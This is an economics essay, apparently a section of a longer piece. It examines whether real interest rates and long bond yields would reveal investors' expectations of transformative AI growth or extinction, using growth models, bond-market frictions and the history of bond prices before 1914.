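The disagreement over the size of the link between growth and real rates matters a great deal for moderate changes in growth. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought very rapid AI progress would raise growth by about one percentage point by 2050. The Ramsey rule with σ at 1 implies that real rates would then rise by one point, while the average coefficient for inflation-linked bonds implies about 0.6 points. Both are smaller than the two-point rise in 2022, which Chow and colleagues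 attributed mostly to inflation, war and monetary policy.

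## How growth can speed up while interest rates stay low

Expected growth may not raise interest rates, even if every investor believes in the technology. The growth may come with a serious risk that investors become poorer, or it may go to people who don't buy bonds. It may also bring new things to spend money on, so that an extra dollar stays valuable even when people are richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledged most of these cases in their 2023 draft, and economists have since built models in which the real interest rate falls as growth speeds up.

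### Uncertainty about growth

Precautionary saving, which people do when the future is unclear, lowers the interest rate in the Ramsey rule by Var/(2σ²). If expected growth rises by Δg, the rate rises by Δg/σ, so the extra variance that would cancel the rise is

$$\Delta\text{Var} = 2\sigma\,\Delta g$$

The table shows how much uncertainty about growth, starting from none, would cancel the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth on interest rates. The second column assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the last. The third assumes that people do not know what average growth will be over the next thirty years.

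| Elasticity σ | Standard deviation of yearly growth | Standard deviation of thirty-year average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 14 points | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 20 points | 3.7 points |

For year-to-year uncertainty to keep interest rates low as growth speeds up, it would have to be several times larger than anything in modern American data. Lasting uncertainty about growth is a more plausible explanation. The updating rule that mimics professional forecasters implies a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points in a thirty-year growth forecast. With σ at 1, AI would have to more than triple that error to offset the effect of a one-point rise in growth on interest rates.

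The formula assumes that growth follows a bell curve, with bad surprises as likely as good ones. Uncertainty about the size of a boom doesn't fit this assumption, because a boom raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none. Chow and colleagues point out that the interest rate must rise in that case. Investors who can't decide whether AI will add one percentage point to growth or ten therefore have no reason to accept low yields, unless they think AI might also leave them poorer than they would have been without it.

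Suppose σ is 1 and there is an 80% chance that AI will double everyone's consumption thirty years from now, compared with a world without AI. An extra dollar would then be worth half as much to people. The thirty-year yield stays the same if consumption falls to a third of its no-AI level in the other 20% of futures, because a dollar is then worth three times as much, and 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 3 = 1. Average consumption would still be 67% higher, which adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. With σ at 0.5, people mind bad outcomes more, so a fall to one half would be enough to keep the yield the same.

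A one-in-five chance that the whole population loses half or more of its consumption is an extreme belief, so uncertainty about the whole economy probably cannot keep interest rates low when people expect a large boom. A loss that size is a much more ordinary risk for an individual household, because AI could take its members' jobs while the economy grows.

Uncertainty can also reduce borrowing by firms. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by the economist Raj Chetty showing that good news about productivity can lower interest rates if investments are irreversible, because firms wait to learn more before they invest. This might apply to companies still deciding how to use AI, but it does not apply to the technology firms building data centres. The effect should also fade as firms learn how well AI works.

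### When the gains go to other people

The simplest version of the Ramsey rule treats the economy as a single household. In reality markets are incomplete: people cannot insure their wages against AI, and most cannot borrow much against income they expect to earn in twenty years. Chow and colleagues summarise a benchmark result by the economist Iván Werning, in which income risk is unrelated to the state of the economy and everyone lives on their current income. The interest rate is then

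$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma} - \gamma$$

Here γ is the effect of income risk on the person who most wants to save. Growth raises the interest rate by as much as before, but from a lower starting point. Chow and colleagues conclude that faster growth still raises the rate when income risk varies with the economy.

That conclusion assumes that γ stays fixed when expected growth changes, but news about AI may change both. If σ is 1, a worker who sees a new 1% chance each year that AI will halve their consumption will accept an interest rate about one percentage point lower. If the same news also raised expected growth by one point, the interest rate would not change.

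The rate can also fall when people know with certainty what will happen to their incomes. Suppose that ρ is 1%, σ is 1, and everyone's income grows by 1% a year, so the interest rate is 2%. AI then raises income growth to 5% a year for half the population and lowers it to −1% for the other half, so the economy grows by 2%. The losers want to save because their incomes will fall, and the winners want to borrow. If the winners can borrow freely, the rate rises to 3%. If they can't borrow against their future income, the losers have no one to lend to, and the rate falls until they stop trying to save. That happens at 1% − 1% = 0%, two points lower than before AI, even though the economy is growing twice as fast.

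Real economies lie somewhere between these two cases. Governments and companies borrow on a large scale, which gives the losers somewhere to put their savings. Winners who already own bonds can sell them to pay for extra consumption, so the borrowing limit matters only once they have no bonds left to sell. The effect is likely to be largest if the winners are young or start with little wealth.

In 2012 Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas described a group of winners who cannot share their gains in advance at all, because they have not yet entered the economy. Future innovators will take business from existing firms, but nobody can buy shares today in companies that don't exist. Economists call the resulting danger to existing workers and investors displacement risk. In a simplified form, if total consumption grows at rate g and newcomers take d points of that growth, today's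 savers set an interest rate of

$$r = \rho + \frac{g-d}{\sigma}$$

Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1, and an economy grows by 4%, with three percentage points of that growth going to newcomers. Its interest rate is 2%, the same as in an economy that grows by 1% with none of the growth going to newcomers. For the rate to stay low during a much larger boom, newcomers would have to take nearly all of the extra growth. That is hard to reconcile with how start-ups usually raise money, since founders sell part of their companies to existing investors long before the profits arrive.

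### Maresca's two models

Caleb Maresca has written one paper in which fear of losing work to AI raises interest rates and a later one, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, in which it lowers them. The later paper considers AI that can automate most human labour in an economy where households differ. Andrews and Farboodi explain that rates could fall because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may get none of those gains, and their labour may lose value, so they expect to consume less even as the economy consumes more.

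In the paper's baseline, where growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero, the risk premium on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. According to the abstract, published on Marginal Revolution, bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly. Someone watching the bond market in this economy would see little change just before the fastest growth in history.

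The Ramsey rule gives a rough estimate of how unequal the gains would have to be. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 11% shared by everyone would give an interest rate of 12%. For a rate of zero, bondholders have to expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year. If they account for 30% of consumption, everyone else's consumption has to grow by about 16% a year. Precautionary saving would also lower the interest rate, so the gap in consumption growth between the two groups may be smaller.

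The weak point is the assumption that bondholders and shareholders are separate groups. Savers who earn nothing on bonds while shares return over 20% have a strong reason to buy shares, and those who do get part of the gains and need bonds less. Many households own no shares, and Andrews and Farboodi cite research in which different people set the prices of safe and risky assets. But pension funds, insurers and wealthy families usually hold both. If they set bond prices, expected gains on their shares should make them less eager to lend, and interest rates should rise.

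Maresca's 2025 model has no such division. All households are identical, and they believe that AI will arrive at some uncertain date, take over all paid work and raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The capital that each household owns at that date then sets its share of AI labour:

$$\text{share of household } i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\text{average of } (k/K)^{\lambda}}$$

Here k is a household's capital and K is the average. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital controls 10% more AI labour. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same amount, so there is nothing to compete for. The table gives first-year interest rates under two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one from Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users thought an early arrival more likely.

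| λ | One-year rate (Cotra) | Thirty-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | Thirty-year rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Competition for AI labour has a large effect because all future wages are at stake, so even a small yearly chance of AI's arrival makes capital much more attractive. Households in the model save about 80% of output at first. Since they all do the same, nobody's share increases, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Maresca concedes that this saving rate is extreme and that real households would respond less.

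In this model, only capital counts in the competition for AI labour, so lenders want higher interest rates to compensate them for giving up their claim on that labour. Meanwhile, the return on capital falls because households accumulate so much of it.

If government bonds also counted as wealth in the competition, lenders would not need this compensation. The interest rate would then equal the return on capital, and the competition would push both down. Whether competition for wealth raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on an assumption about politics and ownership that nobody can check in advance.

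The two models also differ in who gains from AI. In the 2025 model, every household keeps its share of AI labour and benefits from the boom, so nobody has a reason to hoard safe assets. In the 2026 model, the investors who set bond prices own little of what AI makes valuable. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the investors who set Treasury yields expect to own a large part of the AI economy.

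### Gains that go to people who save more

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, presents a model in which interest rates end up lower although workers' wages rise. It relies on evidence that rich households consume a smaller share of their income. Workers in the model spend all their wages. Capital owners get satisfaction from wealth itself as well as from consumption, so they save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

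$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where W is the capital owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy being wealthy. With ρ at 4%, the rate is 2% if θW is 1. If their wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1%. AI leads to this outcome by doing work that people used to do, which shifts income towards the owners of AI. Wages still rise, because firms buy more conventional equipment to go with the AI labour, though workers get a smaller share of total income.

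Rates do not fall straight away. During the boom, companies need savings to pay for AI equipment, which pushes the interest rate up, and it falls only after they have installed enough capital. Caballero's formula for the rate at any moment is

$$i = \rho - \theta c + \text{growth rate of } c$$

where c is the capital owners' consumption. Growth still raises the rate in this formula. The low rates at the end belong to an economy that is rich but has stopped growing, so the model is a poor guide to decades of 30% growth. It does suggest that long-term yields could stay flat if investors expect high rates during the boom and low rates afterwards. Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths would help to detect this, because the yields on medium-length bonds should rise.

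The economy might never reach the low-rate state. In the model, sensible pricing alone cannot bring it about, because the high capital stock is profitable only once it exists. Investors first have to overestimate the returns on AI for long enough to finance the equipment. If they become disappointed too early, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began. Caballero describes the numerical examples as illustrative, so the paper does not estimate how far rates would fall.

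### New goods and keeping up with others

Even if everyone shares equally in the boom and nobody fears losing anything, an extra dollar might stay valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a short comment by Nicholas Decker, distinguishes growth that gives people more of the same things from growth that gives them better or new ones. If AI makes it possible to buy a cure for ageing in 2045, a dollar could be worth more then than it is today, and people might save to buy the cure.

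Philip Trammell, who also worked on the conditions for AI to start a new growth regime, showed that new goods can keep extra consumption valuable however rich people become. A simple version assumes that people spread their spending evenly across the available goods and get tired of each good as they buy more of it. What matters is then spending per good. If consumption grows at rate g and the number of goods at rate n, the interest rate is

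$$r = \rho + \frac{g-n}{\sigma}$$

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, consumption growth of 30% a year gives an interest rate of 31% if no new goods appear and 21% if the number of goods grows by 10% a year. If the number of goods grows as fast as consumption, the interest rate stays at 1%.

New goods have always accompanied measured growth, so the cross-country evidence that rates rise with expected growth already includes their usual effect. New goods may also help explain why Chow and colleagues found that a one-point rise in expected growth raises yields by only about half a point. To keep rates from rising in an AI boom, new goods would have to appear much faster, relative to growth, than they have in the past. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* expects extra consumption to become less valuable in a boom, and expects most investors who foresee one to agree.

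People may also care about how much they have compared with others. Chow and colleagues consider an extreme case in which people care only about the gap between their own consumption and the average. If growth then adds the same amount to everyone's consumption, the gap does not change, so people have no reason to save less and the interest rate stays the same. They add that if people care even partly about the level of their own consumption, rapid growth would still raise the rate.

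The result depends on how people compare their consumption with the average. Suppose they care about the ratio of the two instead of the gap. As the average rises, an extra dollar improves the ratio by less, so a dollar loses value at the same rate as the economy grows. The interest rate is then ρ + g for any value of σ, so it rises one for one with growth. Economists have little evidence about which comparison people make when everyone is getting richer quickly, so concern for relative consumption is a weak reason to expect low rates.

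### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board, estimates how much the demand for insurance against displacement could raise the price of AI shares. AI agents generated the paper from Chen's outline. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would choose to block AI, is incorrect as stated, but the pricing results do not depend on it.

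The model assumes a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half. The leap also halves the typical household's share of total consumption, so its own consumption falls by 25%. The household is very averse to risk, so an extra dollar would be worth 3.2 times as much to it after the leap. Dividends from AI shares would rise 3.2-fold and those from other shares only 1.2-fold, so AI shares pay most when the household needs the money. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividends.

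| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that the leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the model, with a 1% yearly chance of the leap, AI shares cost twice as much relative to dividends as other shares. The paper compares this with the NASDAQ index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. Investors who expect AI companies to make large profits would also pay high prices, so the comparison can't show that anyone is buying AI shares as insurance.

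A safe bond still pays after the leap, so the same assumptions also determine its interest rate. A 1% yearly chance of the leap lowers the rate by about 2.4 points. If the household kept its share of total consumption, the leap would make it 50% richer, and the same 1% chance would raise the rate by about 0.9 points. The technology and growth are the same in both cases, so the rate moves in opposite directions only because the gains are divided differently.

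In this model, expensive AI shares and low bond yields can therefore have the same cause. However, households that insure themselves with shares have less need for bonds. If households could also buy the stakes that founders and early investors hold in private AI companies, they would be fully insured, AI shares would lose most of their premium, and the interest rate would rise as the Ramsey rule implies.

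Government transfers would work similarly. Suppose the household starts with 70% of total consumption, and after the leap the government taxes AI owners' consumption at 30% and loses 15% of the revenue to waste. By the paper's formula, the household's consumption would rise by about 10% instead of falling by 25%. Investors who expected such a policy would have little reason to hoard safe assets, so bond yields depend partly on what people expect governments to do with the gains.

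### What happens to the extinction signal

New goods and comparisons with other people can cancel the effect of growth on interest rates, but Chow and colleagues note that neither cancels the effect of extinction risk. An investor who fears extinction still wants to spend now, because nobody will be around later to buy the new goods or compare themselves with others. If new goods and comparisons were the only reasons for low yields, low yields would still be good evidence that investors did not expect extinction, though they would no longer show how much growth investors expected.

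Extinction risk still raises the interest rate, but income risk and displacement lower it, so these effects can offset each other. In Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by about 1.1 percentage points, whereas a 1% chance of a leap that displaces households would lower it by 2.4. The rate would not change if about two thirds of possible leaps led to extinction and one third to displacement. Yields could therefore stay flat even if investors feared both outcomes.

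Caballero's model does not include extinction, but its formula suggests that wealthy savers would weaken the effect of extinction risk on interest rates. Extinction risk makes people more impatient, which raises ρ. The interest rate is ρ/(1 + θW), so if θW is 1 and wealth stays the same, a one-point rise in ρ raises the rate by only half a point.

Bond prices also allow a partial check that does not require choosing between these models. Andrews and Farboodi compare an ordinary bond with an inflation-linked one that pays out on the same date. Both are worthless after extinction, so a higher risk of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the ratio moves, something else must have changed, such as expected inflation or how much people would value money in the futures where they survive. But if yields change and the ratio does not, extinction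 risk is not necessarily the cause, because households that fear for their jobs could save more and bid up both bonds equally.

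## Why bond prices may not reflect what investors know

Yields could stay low before an AI boom because investors correctly expect bondholders to gain little from it, because the people who expect a boom can't profit from their belief, or because many buyers of long bonds aren't forecasting growth. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues invited anyone who thought the market was wrong to bet on rising real rates. Nearly four years of prices now show what that bet would have earned and why few investors would have risked much on it.

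### Selling a thirty-year bond short

A trader who expects a bond's price to fall can sell it short by borrowing the bond, selling it, and later buying it back to return to the lender. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) suit a bet on real interest rates because a change in expected inflation alone should not move their price much.

The thirty-year TIPS yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, according to the Federal Reserve series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* on FRED. At that yield, each rise of one basis point cuts the bond's price by about 0.24%, so a trader who had borrowed and sold $1 million of bonds would gain about $2,400. The trader would owe the lender 1.42% interest a year plus the increase in the bond's principal from inflation, but interest on the cash from the sale would cover most of that. The position would cost 0.42% a year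 if the cash earned one point more than inflation, and 1.42% if it only kept up with inflation. Yields therefore had to rise by 2 to 6 basis points a year for the trader to break even, before any fee for borrowing the bond.

The last row of the table needs an estimate. The ordinary thirty-year Treasury yielded 5.295% on 23 November 2026. According to Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, the part of that yield that compensates for inflation had stayed between 2.2 and 2.3 percentage points for two years. Subtracting it leaves a real yield of about 3.0%. The values exclude inflation and assume the ageing bond yields the same as a new one.

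| Month | Thirty-year real yield | Value of the bond sold in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.42% | $100 |
| October 2023 | 2.48% | $78 |
| September 2024 | 1.93% | $89 |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | $75 |
| November 2026 | about 3.0% | $71 |

On each $100 of bonds, the trader gained about $28 on the price and paid about $5.50 in interest. Including up to $4 earned on the cash, the profit was $23 to $27, or 6% to 7% a year. Nvidia's market value rose about fivefold between mid-2023 and October 2025, so a believer in AI who bought its shares did far better.

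Inflation makes a short seller's dollar profit on TIPS smaller than the fall in their price. Enna describes a thirty-year TIPS that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 at a yield of 2.473%, which corresponds to a price of about $98. At the August auction the yield was 2.973% and the price $88.32. But the principal had grown by 3% with consumer prices, so buying the bond back cost $91.02, which reduced a short seller's gain from almost $10 to $7.

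The profit does not show that the traders' belief about AI was right, because a short seller earns the same money whatever raises yields. Under the formula given earlier, a rise of 1.6 points caused entirely by AI would mean that investors had come to see a 38% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. But Enna attributes the rise in 2026 mostly to the inflation that followed war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by the government and companies. In Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts partly blame borrowing by AI companies. That would link the rise to AI, but through the cost of data centres rather than through households that expect to be rich.

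Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in yields would cut the value of a fund of long TIPS by 60%. They multiplied the rise by the fund's duration, which overstates the fall and therefore a short seller's gain, because bond prices drop by less with each further rise in yields. For the thirty-year bond, the same method gives a fall of 73%, while the exact calculation gives about 50%. They also mentioned funds that short bonds for their customers, including one that triples the bet. These funds reset their positions daily. If bonds fall 5% one day and recover fully the next, the tripled fund gains 15% and then loses 15.8%, leaving its customers with a 3% loss.

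#### Being right too early

Most short sellers put up only a fraction of the value of the bonds they borrow, and the lender demands more collateral if the price rises. A trader who sold short in October 2023, at a yield of 2.48%, and put up $10 for each $100 of bonds would have lost the full $10 by September 2024, when the bond's price had risen 14%. Yields were half a point above their October 2023 level by late 2026, but the trader would have had to close the position two years earlier.

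Someone who made the same bet in February 2010, at 2.16%, did much worse. By November 2021 the thirty-year real yield had fallen to −0.44%. After inflation, the bond had risen from $100 to about $149, and the seller had paid about $25 in interest. The monthly average yield did not exceed its starting level until October 2023. AI improved greatly over those thirteen years, so even a trader who had foreseen its progress perfectly would have lost most of the money staked.

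A successful bet on rising yields may also be worth little to the investor. Someone who fears extinction profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If a dangerous AI appeared overnight, yields would never adjust. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it would require both a very sudden arrival and unusually slow markets. Investors who expect an AI boom also have less incentive to bet on it, because an extra dollar matters less to people who expect to be rich soon.

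Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing money now and spending it, which does not depend on the market correcting itself. But few people can borrow at the government's rate. Suppose a household's normal discount rate is 2% and it has to pay three points more than the Treasury, or 4.4% after inflation. Extra borrowing makes sense only if the household puts the chance of extinction above about 2.4% a year. Households that think the risk is lower have no reason to borrow more, so their fears don't affect bond prices.

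### Why professional traders may leave an error alone

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in "The Limits of Arbitrage" (1997) why a price can stay wrong even when a few specialists know the right one. Specialists mostly trade with other people's money. Their clients cannot judge the strategy itself, so they judge its recent results, and they withdraw money after a loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that starts with F₁ and puts D of it into a trade that loses a fraction ℓ is left with

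$$F_2 = F_1 - a\,D\,\ell$$

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, the fund loses only what the trade lost. Suppose a fund has $100 million in the short position just described and loses 14%. With a at 3, its clients withdraw another $28 million and it keeps $58 million. The fund then has to close much of its position by buying bonds, which pushes the price further from where its managers think it should be. They know this in advance, so they take a smaller position to begin with.

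This problem grows with the time a forecast takes to pay off. Between January 2011 and January 2026, the thirty-year real yield typically moved by about 0.7 points from one January to the next. A 20% chance of explosive growth beginning in twenty years would raise the thirty-year yield by 0.7 points, according to an earlier calculation. A trader who knew about that chance when everyone else thought it was zero would therefore be betting on a yield change about the size of a typical year's movement.

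If other investors took ten years to accept the trader's view, yields would rise by 7 basis points a year. The short seller would earn about 1.7% a year from this, before holding costs of between 0.4% and 1.4%. To clients, the returns would look like luck for the whole decade. A larger mispricing offers more profit, but even a correction of three percentage points, spread evenly over ten years, would be only about 1.4 times the typical random movement in yields over that period.

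The short seller can profit before the AI arrives, though, because yields rise as soon as other investors change their minds. That could happen within weeks of an impressive demonstration. Shleifer and Vishny's argument is much weaker for someone who expects a shock within a year or two than for someone who expects opinion to change gradually.

### Investors who need long bonds

Pension funds and life insurers buy long bonds because they have promised payments decades ahead. A fund that owes $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, needs $55 today if the real yield is 2% and $74 if it is 1%. When yields fall, the fund is short of money unless it owns bonds whose value rises by the same amount. Its managers therefore buy long bonds almost regardless of what they think about growth, and a fall in yields can make them buy more.

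Dimitri Vayanos and Jean-Luc Vila built the standard model of a market with such buyers, published in 2021. Each of these investors has a "preferred habitat", a range of maturities it wants to hold. Arbitrageurs trade across all maturities and would make long yields equal the average of expected short rates, if they did not mind risk. Because they do mind it, they demand an extra return. In the simplest version, where only the short rate is uncertain, the extra yearly return on a bond with duration T is roughly

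$$\text{extra return} = a\,\sigma^2\,T\,Q$$

Here a is the arbitrageurs' dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of short-rate changes, and Q is the total interest-rate risk they must hold. Strong demand from pension funds leaves arbitrageurs with less risk and lowers long yields. If the funds want more long bonds than exist, Q becomes negative and long bonds yield less than the short rates investors expect. The model also implies that long yields react too little when expected short rates change, because arbitrageurs limit their positions. So if well-informed traders expected high rates in the 2040s, today's long yields would reflect only part of that expectation.

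The British fifty-year bond mentioned earlier, which sold in 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%, shows how strong such demand can be. Suppose households discount the future by 1% a year and σ in the Ramsey rule is 1. They would accept that yield only if they expected their consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year, a fall of more than 80% over the life of the bond. Nobody was forecasting that, but British pension funds needed long inflation-linked bonds and there were few to buy.

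The same investors can also push yields up. In September 2022, after the British government announced unfunded tax cuts, pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell them to raise cash. Thirty-year yields rose by more than a percentage point within days, until the Bank of England started buying bonds.

The size of these effects depends on how many other investors will step in when demand changes. Somogyi, Wallen and Xu (2025), in *What Treasury Auctions Reveal About Investor Demand*, estimate that a 1% increase in the supply of US Treasuries raised long-term yields by 2 basis points before 2010 and has raised them by 9 since. They find that this weaker demand coincided with less foreign buying and with bonds being harder to trade. Du, Hébert and Li (2022), in *Intermediary Balance Sheets and the Treasury Yield Curve*, show that the banks that deal in Treasuries switched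 from betting against them, on balance, to owning them after the 2008 financial crisis. Holding any position uses up a dealer's limited balance sheet, so yields can move within a range before trading against the movement becomes profitable for dealers.

Economists still know little about how different bond investors respond to changes in the market. Tabova and Warnock (2022), in *Preferred Habitats and Timing in the World's Safe Asset*, argue that researchers often infer investors' behaviour from aggregate statistics because they lack clear information about the largest portfolios. Jansen, Li and Schmid (2024), in *Granular Treasury Demand with Arbitrageurs*, assembled data on most of the Treasury market to estimate how each type of investor, including the central bank, responds at each maturity.

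#### Governments and central banks

Central banks buy bonds to influence the economy, so their purchases don't reflect a forecast of growth. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the US Federal Reserve capped long-term Treasury yields at 2.5% from 1942 to 1951 to help pay for the war, and kept the cap while inflation reached 14% in 1947. Yields in those years don't show what investors expected. The Bank of Japan has run a similar policy since 2012 and owns more than half of Japan's government bonds.

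Government bond purchases can also lower yields without a formal cap. In 2017 the Federal Reserve economists Brian Bonis, Jane Ihrig and Min Wei estimated that the bonds the Fed had bought since the financial crisis were holding the ten-year yield down by about one percentage point. Much smaller interventions can hurt short sellers. The day before the August 2026 auction, the Treasury announced that it would double its buybacks of long-term bonds, and thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points. Enna puts the extra buying at about $2 billion a week, which is tiny relative to the market.

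### What buyers pay for safety and easy trading

Some investors accept a lower return on Treasuries because the bonds are safe and easy to sell. Economists call the return they give up the convenience yield. Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen measured it in 2012 by comparing Treasury yields with those on other safe bonds as the supply of Treasuries rose and fell. When Treasuries are scarce, buyers pay more for these qualities and the gap in yields widens. Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen concluded that safety and ease of sale lowered Treasury yields by an average of 73 basis points between 1926 and 2008.

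The safety premium on Treasuries has since largely disappeared. Lustig compares Treasury yields with those of the highest-rated corporate bonds, after using the price of default insurance to remove the companies' credit risk. The gap was about 30 to 60 basis points before the 2008 crisis and jumped to about 300 during it. Since 2022 it has been close to zero and at times negative. This decline could have raised Treasury yields by half a percentage point with no change in investors' views of technology. The premium was probably already small by January 2023, which makes it a weaker explanation for the low yields at that time.

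Inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) trade less easily than ordinary Treasuries, so buyers want a higher yield, and part of a measured real rate is compensation for this inconvenience. In a 2014 paper, Matthias Fleckenstein, Francis Longstaff and Hanno Lustig combined TIPS with contracts that exchange inflation-linked payments for fixed ones, to produce the same payments as an ordinary Treasury bond. The combination should have cost the same as the ordinary bond, but it was cheaper. Its yield was higher by about 55 basis points on average, and at times by more than 200.

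Traders could have profited from that gap without forecasting anything, by buying the cheap package, selling the expensive bond and letting the two identical sets of payments cancel out. If they left such a simple error in place, they could easily have left one that depends on when AI will transform the economy.

The table collects the sizes of these effects and adds the AI signal calculated earlier for comparison.

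| Influence | Effect on long yields, in basis points | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for safety and easy trading | 73 lower | Average, 1926–2008 |
| Demand for safety, compared with corporate bonds | 30 to 60 lower | Before 2008 |
| The same measure | About zero | Since 2022 |
| Federal Reserve's bond holdings | About 100 lower | 2017 |
| 1% more Treasuries | 2 higher | Before 2010 |
| 1% more Treasuries | 9 higher | Since 2010 |
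| TIPS being harder to trade | 55 higher, on TIPS only | Average, 2004–2009 |
| 20% chance of explosive growth in twenty years | 70 higher | Calculated |

Several of these influences are about as large as the AI signal, and they change over time. Subtracting them one by one would leave an error larger than the signal.

### Faster growth can make government debt safer

Good news about growth might even lower Treasury yields. Lustig argues this with Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, partly to explain why yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. Their starting point is that taxes ultimately pay for government debt. The debt is worth the budget surpluses that investors expect, leaving out interest payments:

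$$D = \sum_{t} \frac{E[T_t - G_t]}{(1+r+\varphi)^t}$$

T is tax revenue, G is spending other than interest, r is the interest rate, and φ is a premium for the risk that surpluses are smaller than expected. Faster growth raises T more than G. Under CBO's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Higher wages push people into higher tax brackets but have less effect on spending. The cost of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, depends mostly on how many older people there are. Social Security pensions respond only slowly to higher wages because they rise with inflation once someone retires.

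Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of the $32.1 trillion outstanding. They allow for the higher interest rates that growth theory predicts, which remove about half of the gain. With an extra half a percentage point of annual growth, debt in 2055 would be about 124% of GDP instead of 172%.

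Their estimates of the effect on yields are less consistent. They write that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully took the effect into account, but elsewhere in the same post they give a figure of 101. The difference may come from the average duration they assume for the debt. A 4% rise in the debt's value implies a fall in yields of roughly 70 basis points if the duration is 5.8 years, and roughly 100 if it is 4. They also give two figures for how much revenue rises with each 1% rise in GDP, 1.07% and 1.53%. Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a study for the German state development bank KfW, cites the 1.53% figure but assumes that yields would fall by only 30 basis points, and calls even that an upper bound.

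The larger figures are hard to believe. If each extra tenth of a point of growth lowered yields by 70 basis points, half a point would lower them by 3.5 points, eliminating most of the ten-year yield. The valuation also depends on surpluses far in the future. Over the next thirty years, expected surpluses are worth minus $12.5 trillion because the government will run deficits. The debt has a positive value only because Lustig, Kung and Paron assume large surpluses after 2055, and they choose the size of those surpluses to match the debt's current market price.

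The evidence is better for the first step, that investors respond to news about the budget. Lustig reports that the ten-year yield rose by a cumulative 4.33 percentage points on days with large deficit news between 1997 and 2022. A discovery that made deficits smaller should then lower yields, but Congress could spend the windfall. Bales recounts how tax cuts, two wars and a financial crisis soon eliminated the $5.6 trillion in surpluses that CBO projected in 2001.

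AI might also raise less revenue than other sources of growth. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, lists five possible offsets. People may live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers may need support, income may shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital, interest costs may rise, and an AI arms race may increase defence spending. The shift to capital seems the most damaging, because the argument depends on rising wages pushing workers into higher tax brackets.

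This fiscal channel matters most for forecasts based on bond yields when growth is expected to rise modestly. Its effect on real yields is also smaller than its effect on nominal yields. Of the 101-basis-point fall in yields, Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute 39 to lower expected inflation, which should leave TIPS yields unchanged. The rest comes from a lower term premium and a higher convenience yield, and there are limits to how far the first can fall and the second can rise. If investors became convinced that growth would reach 30% a year, then under the Ramsey rule the real rate would rise by many times more than a safer government budget could lower it. The channel could therefore hide an extra half percentage point of growth, but not transformative AI. An investor who shorted bonds because they expected AI to bring an ordinary productivity boom could lose money because the boom itself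 lowered yields.

### 1914 and 2020

Sceptics of market foresight often cite the First World War. In a 2008 paper on financial markets before the two world wars, the historian Niall Ferguson found that bond investors in London gave little sign of expecting a general war until the last days of July 1914, although Austria-Hungary's heir had been assassinated on 28 June. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, after which investors could not easily sell.

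By the summer of 1914, people had publicly debated the possibility of war for years, so investors did not lack information. But the great powers had come through crises over Morocco and the Balkans without fighting one another, and a sensible investor might have put the chance of war that summer at 5%. If war would cut a bond's price by 30%, a 5% chance of war lowers the price by only 1.5%. That raises a perpetual bond's yield from 3.4% to about 3.45%. Bond prices in early July 1914 are therefore consistent with either complacency or a reasonable belief that war was unlikely.

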